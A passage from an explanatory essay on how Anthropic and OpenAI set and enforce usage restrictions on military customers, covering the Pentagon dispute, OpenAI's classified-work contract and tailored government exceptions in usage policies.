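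The war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement, showed how little a developer may know about the use of its model. The American military used Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. There is no public proof that Claude helped select the school. Even if it did, a strike that a person approved would not obviously break a ban on autonomous warfare. But Anthropic couldn't check whether its rule had been broken without knowing whether Claude was used in the strike.

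Anthropic could train Claude to refuse forbidden tasks without monitoring how the department uses it. This would work poorly for these two rules, though, because Claude may be unable to tell from a list of phone numbers whether the owners are Americans, and it can't tell from a request to rank targets whether an officer will review the answer. The D.C. Circuit also counted trained restrictions as manipulation. Under that decision, a developer that builds its limits into the model gives the department a legal reason to exclude it. If the developer leaves the limits in the contract instead, it has to trust the department to comply.

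### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it had red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract tied the limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and department policies, and OpenAI said the versions in force at signing would apply even if the government later changed them. Within days, after criticism, the two sides added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

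OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the department's business, so he isn't a neutral judge. The arrangement could let OpenAI notice misuse that Anthropic would miss, if OpenAI's cleared staff see enough of the traffic. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published don't show how much those staff see, or whether they could stop a use the department considered lawful.

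Anthropic and OpenAI set similar-sounding red lines, but Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law allowed them, while OpenAI largely accepted the law as the boundary. OpenAI's approach meets the government's objection to a private veto but offers less protection where the law has gaps. If OpenAI's safety systems blocked a task the department wanted, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might apply to OpenAI as well. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the government could use FASCSA against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

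In November 2026 OpenAI added its existing national security principles to its usage policy, which makes it easier for the public to hold the company to them. But because OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, readers can't tell from the public text exactly which rules the department has to follow.

### Tailored terms for governments

Anthropic's usage policy has a similar exception. In contracts with "certain governmental customers", Anthropic may adapt the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority. It may do so only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the harms the policy addresses.

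There is a good reason for such a clause. A ban on breaking into other people's computers makes sense for an anonymous subscriber, but an intelligence agency may have legal authority to do it and may answer to courts or legislators. Without exceptions, a developer would have to turn away every such agency or weaken the rule for everyone.

The exception can also cause confusion about what a developer forbids. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both bans are in the public policy, but Anthropic had offered in the negotiations to drop all but two of its restrictions on the department. Michael's complaint makes more sense for defence contractors, since a company that buys Claude on ordinary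 terms to design missiles would break the public policy.

The larger drawback is that the customers with the most power to do harm can negotiate their rules in private. The clinic has to accept the policy as written, while a government with armed forces and a surveillance service may get an exemption from parts of it. Anthropic alone judges whether the remaining safeguards are adequate, and the clause doesn't list any restrictions that every government contract must include. Anthropic could publish which rules it has relaxed for governments and which it will never relax, without revealing how any agency uses Claude.
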